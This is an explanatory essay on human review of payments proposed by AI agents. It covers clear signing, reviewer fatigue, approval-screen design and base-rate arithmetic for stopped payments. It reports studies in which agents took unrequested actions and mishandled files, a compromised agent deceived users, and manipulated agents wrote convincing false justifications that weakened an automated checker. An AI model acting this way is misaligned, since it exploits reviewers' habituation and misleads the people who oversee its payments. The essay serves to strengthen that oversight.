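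Careful signers can try to check the details of each transaction themselves. According to Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), this means decoding the transaction on a computer, confirming that its hash matches the one on the signing device, and then repeating the check on a second computer. The security firm calls this an impossible burden. A finance manager with twenty payments to approve is unlikely to do it for each one.

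In May 2026, a group of wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched a standard called Clear Signing, which does the translation for the signer:

1. The developers of a smart contract publish a description of what its functions do, in a shared format.
2. Independent reviewers check the description and vouch for it.
3. The wallet's developers decide which reviewers and sources to trust.
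4. When a transaction arrives, the wallet finds the matching description and shows the signer a readable version, such as "Send 18,000 USDC" followed by the recipient's address.

Other methods leave out some of this meaning. Simulation software predicts how a transaction will change the account's balance, but Ledger's *Clear Signing* notes that a legitimate transfer to another blockchain can look like a total loss. A contract's list of functions can help decode a transaction, but a malicious contract's list can be deceptive. Ledger makes signing devices and began work on the standard, so it has an interest in the standard's success.

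Clear Signing works only for contracts that somebody has described. Four Pillars, a research firm, lists coverage and whom to trust among Clear Signing's open problems. If many transactions still appear as code, signers may get used to approving it. A trusted reviewer could also vouch for a wrong description, which would then mislead every signer who relied on it.

Even a perfect display can't show whether a payment is a good idea. If a forged invoice contains the forger's address, the device will show that address correctly. The manager still has to compare it with an address the company obtained from the supplier some other way. The manager should approve bank transfers in the bank's app, which shows the actual payee and amount, but the app can't show whether the supplier sent the invoice either.

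### Why people approve bad requests

Reviewers can miss problems even when their screens show accurate information. Habituation means people respond less to a prompt the more often they see it. Automation bias is a tendency to accept an automated system's output and stop looking for evidence against it. Both could affect a manager who has approved an agent's invoices for months.

The largest recent test concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the test, for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

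Fatigue can explain only part of this, because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on. Part of the later fall may also come from who reached 50 requests, since people who click quickly get through more. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but they had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most requests with an automated checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the 116 the checker missed, the testers caught six. A person who reviews everything a checker has passed may therefore add less protection than a company expects.

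In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested choices closer to shopping. The 113 participants worked outside the software industry and supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. When participants had to approve every action, 35% approved an unrequested $12 travel insurance policy and 32% approved a $25 airport lounge pass.

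Another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. They got about 11 requests each instead of 18, but 61% of those asked about each purchase approved it. Overall, this group blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed everything. Fewer requests didn't make people more careful, at least over a session this short.

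Some participants may have wanted the insurance, since an action the user didn't request isn't necessarily a bad one. No real money was at stake. Yan also assigned some late recruits only to the group that set rules, so the groups weren't fully randomised. The results are better evidence that people accept plausible extras than that they would approve an obvious theft.

A reviewer's confidence is a poor sign of careful review. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes subtly defective. Participants who missed the subtle defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a review of research on oversight, describes people treating fluent writing or citations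 as a sign of accuracy. A bookkeeper could similarly trust a neatly formatted invoice with a purchase order number, even if the number belongs to another order.

Deliberate deception is even harder to detect. *Are You Sure?* (2026) tested 303 people in scenarios where an attacker had compromised the agent helping them, and only 8.6% noticed the deception. In some scenarios, experts in the field were more susceptible than other people, so an experienced finance manager may not be immune.

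### How approval changes with experience

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave a figure of 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. They may find plans easier to judge, or they may have their own ideas about how to do the work.

People tend to review fewer of an agent's requests as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when something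 goes wrong.

That shift suits coding better than payments, because a programmer can often undo a bad edit after noticing it, but a bookkeeper who notices a bad instant transfer is too late to cancel it. Watching payments works only if a delay leaves time to cancel them.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work, not only growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports had both problems.

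Payments should be easier to review than code. An invoice has a payee, an amount and usually an order to compare it with, while a short command can run a long program that the user hasn't read. A finance manager may also handle fewer requests and have more reason to be careful with them. But programmers are experts reviewing their own work, and they still approve requests they haven't understood. Coding data is good evidence that people tire of frequent, hard-to-interpret requests, but the 13.6% figure isn't a reliable estimate for a finance department.

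### When most stopped payments are good ones

A reviewer can be fairly accurate and still be wrong about most of the payments they stop. Suppose a company's agent makes 200 payments a day, of which two (1%) are bad. The reviewer catches 80% of bad payments and wrongly stops 2% of good ones. On average, the reviewer stops 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 bad payments and 198 × 0.02 = 3.96 good ones each day, so about 29% of the stops are correct.

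More generally, let p and d again be the share of payments that are bad and the chance of catching a bad one, and let f be the chance of wrongly stopping a good one. The share of stops that are right is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Good payments outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so a reviewer who wrongly stops just 2% of good payments will stop more good payments than bad ones. Even if that reviewer caught every bad payment, only 34% of the stopped payments would be bad. Cutting wrong stops from 2% to 0.4% of good payments would help much more, raising the share of stopped payments that are bad from 29% to 67%.

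This reviewer approves 194 of the 200 payments, or 97%, the same rate as Claude Code's users. A colleague who stopped six payments a day at random would also approve 97% but would catch only 3% of the bad ones, so you can't tell from an approval rate whether a reviewer is paying attention.

Raising the threshold cuts the workload. The table is based on the assumptions that 60 of the 200 daily payments exceed $500 and ten exceed $5,000, that 1% of payments are bad regardless of size, and that each review takes eight minutes.

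| Payments reviewed | Number a day | Review time a day | Stops a day | Bad payments stopped | Bad payments nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 26.7 hours | 5.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Above $500 | 60 | 8 hours | 1.7 | 0.48 | 1.4 |
| Above $5,000 | 10 | 1.3 hours | 0.28 | 0.08 | 1.9 |

The higher threshold makes the work manageable, but in every row, only 29% of the payments the reviewer stops are actually bad. That share changes only if the company sends the reviewer a riskier group of payments. If 5% of the referred payments were bad, 68% of the stops would be correct.

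The table also assumes that the reviewer is as careful when checking 200 payments as when checking 60. If reviewing all 200 cut the catch rate from 80% to below 24%, the company would stop more bad payments by reviewing only the 60 largest. Anthropic's testers saw a drop of roughly that proportion between early requests and those after the fiftieth, though the average over a whole day would drop less.

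### Fewer referrals and better information

Amount alone is a poor basis for choosing which payments a person reviews. A policy engine can also flag payments to new bank accounts, invoices that don't match an order, and payments the company couldn't recover. A changed account number on a $900 bill may deserve more attention than the usual $6,000 rent. Yan's results suggest that sending reviewers fewer requests isn't enough, so each remaining request needs to include the reason the payment is unusual.

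An automated checker could choose some of these payments for human review. Anthropic reported that its checker for coding actions wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. At those rates, a checker for the 200 payments would stop about 2.5 a day, and 68% of those stops would be correct. But the 17% comes from only 52 actions, which were not chosen to represent payments. Human reviewers also would not see the bad payments the checker missed.

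A stated reason for each payment can help if the reviewer can check it. "Final payment for the server, order 4417, delivered on Tuesday" gives the reviewer an order and a delivery to look up, while "Urgent and already agreed" gives them nothing to check. A manipulated agent could write a convincing reason for any payment, so Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automated checker. The checker was worse at catching actions the user hadn't authorised when it also saw the agent's messages and tool results. People can't easily ignore an explanation they have already read, so the approval screen should show the order and the payee's history before the agent's reason.

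Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this kind of screen. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent later asks to send the auditor a file containing the full invoice data. A conventional request names the file and the recipient, and both look fine.

The researchers assigned each of 80 volunteers to one of four screens and had them each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The conventional screen gave a short description of the action. Another added the exact details, and a third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The last screen contained the same facts as the log but linked them into a statement of what the action would do.

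| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Good requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 33% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| Instruction and stated consequence | 24% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the plausible range for the difference included zero. People also took about twice as long as they did with the short description.

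Refusing good requests matters more outside the experiment, where unsafe requests are rare. At the same error rates, reviewers using the best screen would stop about 30 of the 200 payments each day, and only 5% of those stops would be correct. Reviewers who rarely saw bad payments would probably refuse fewer good ones, but they might also miss more bad ones.

### Testing reviewers and calling suppliers

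A company can measure its reviewers by planting bad payments among the real ones. Ten tests are enough to distinguish a good reviewer from a poor one. Someone who catches 80% of bad payments will catch at least six of the ten 97% of the time, while someone who catches 20% will do so less than 1% of the time. The results would give the company separate evidence of whether reviewers are paying attention, which it needs before it uses its catch rate to set a threshold.

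Planting two bad payments a day would also double the number the reviewer sees, raising the share of stops that are correct from 29% to 45%. Experience of being fooled may help too. *Are You Sure?* reports that, after training based on its scenarios, more than 90% of the people who perceived the risk said they had become more cautious, though this doesn't show that they would catch the next attack.

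The planted test payments need to resemble real fraud, such as a payment to a familiar supplier with one digit of the account number changed. If they all contain an obvious error, reviewers will learn to spot the tests. The engine must also refuse to send a planted payment even if the reviewer approves it. Each test also takes up a reviewer's time, so a company that plants too many will cause some of the fatigue it wants to measure.

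Calling the payee gives the bookkeeper information that doesn't come from the agent or the invoice. If a supplier's account number changes, the bookkeeper should call a number the company already had, since a forger can put a false phone number on the invoice. The agent shouldn't make the call or supply the number. A short call is worthwhile for a new account or a large irreversible payment, but calling about all 200 payments would annoy suppliers and take most of the day.

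Calling the payee wouldn't catch every problem. Revlon's lenders could have confirmed their account details, and Citibank would still have overpaid them unless it had also told them the amount. A dishonest supplier would confirm its own inflated bill. In these cases, the reviewer needs to check the payment against the loan records or the order.

### What review does besides catching errors

Human review may still deter bad payments even when reviewers miss most of them. An employee who knows that a colleague will look at each invoice may decide not to forge one. If the colleague catches only 20% of forgeries, and each review is independent, someone who submits ten has only an 11% chance of avoiding detection. This benefit is hard to measure because nobody can count the thefts that never happened.

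The threat of detection works best on people who have something to lose. It may discourage an employee or a local supplier, but it won't do much to deter hackers in another country or an AI agent.

Review also makes a specific person responsible for a payment. That person has a reason to ask for the missing order, and can tell the company later what the screen showed and why the payment looked right. At Citibank, the approvers' explanations helped the court find that all three had misunderstood the same fields, which gave the bank a specific problem to fix.

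But holding reviewers responsible helps only if they have the time and authority to refuse a payment. Blaming a manager who has to check 200 payments a day won't make the next forgery easier to catch. The company would do better to send fewer payments for review or hire more reviewers.
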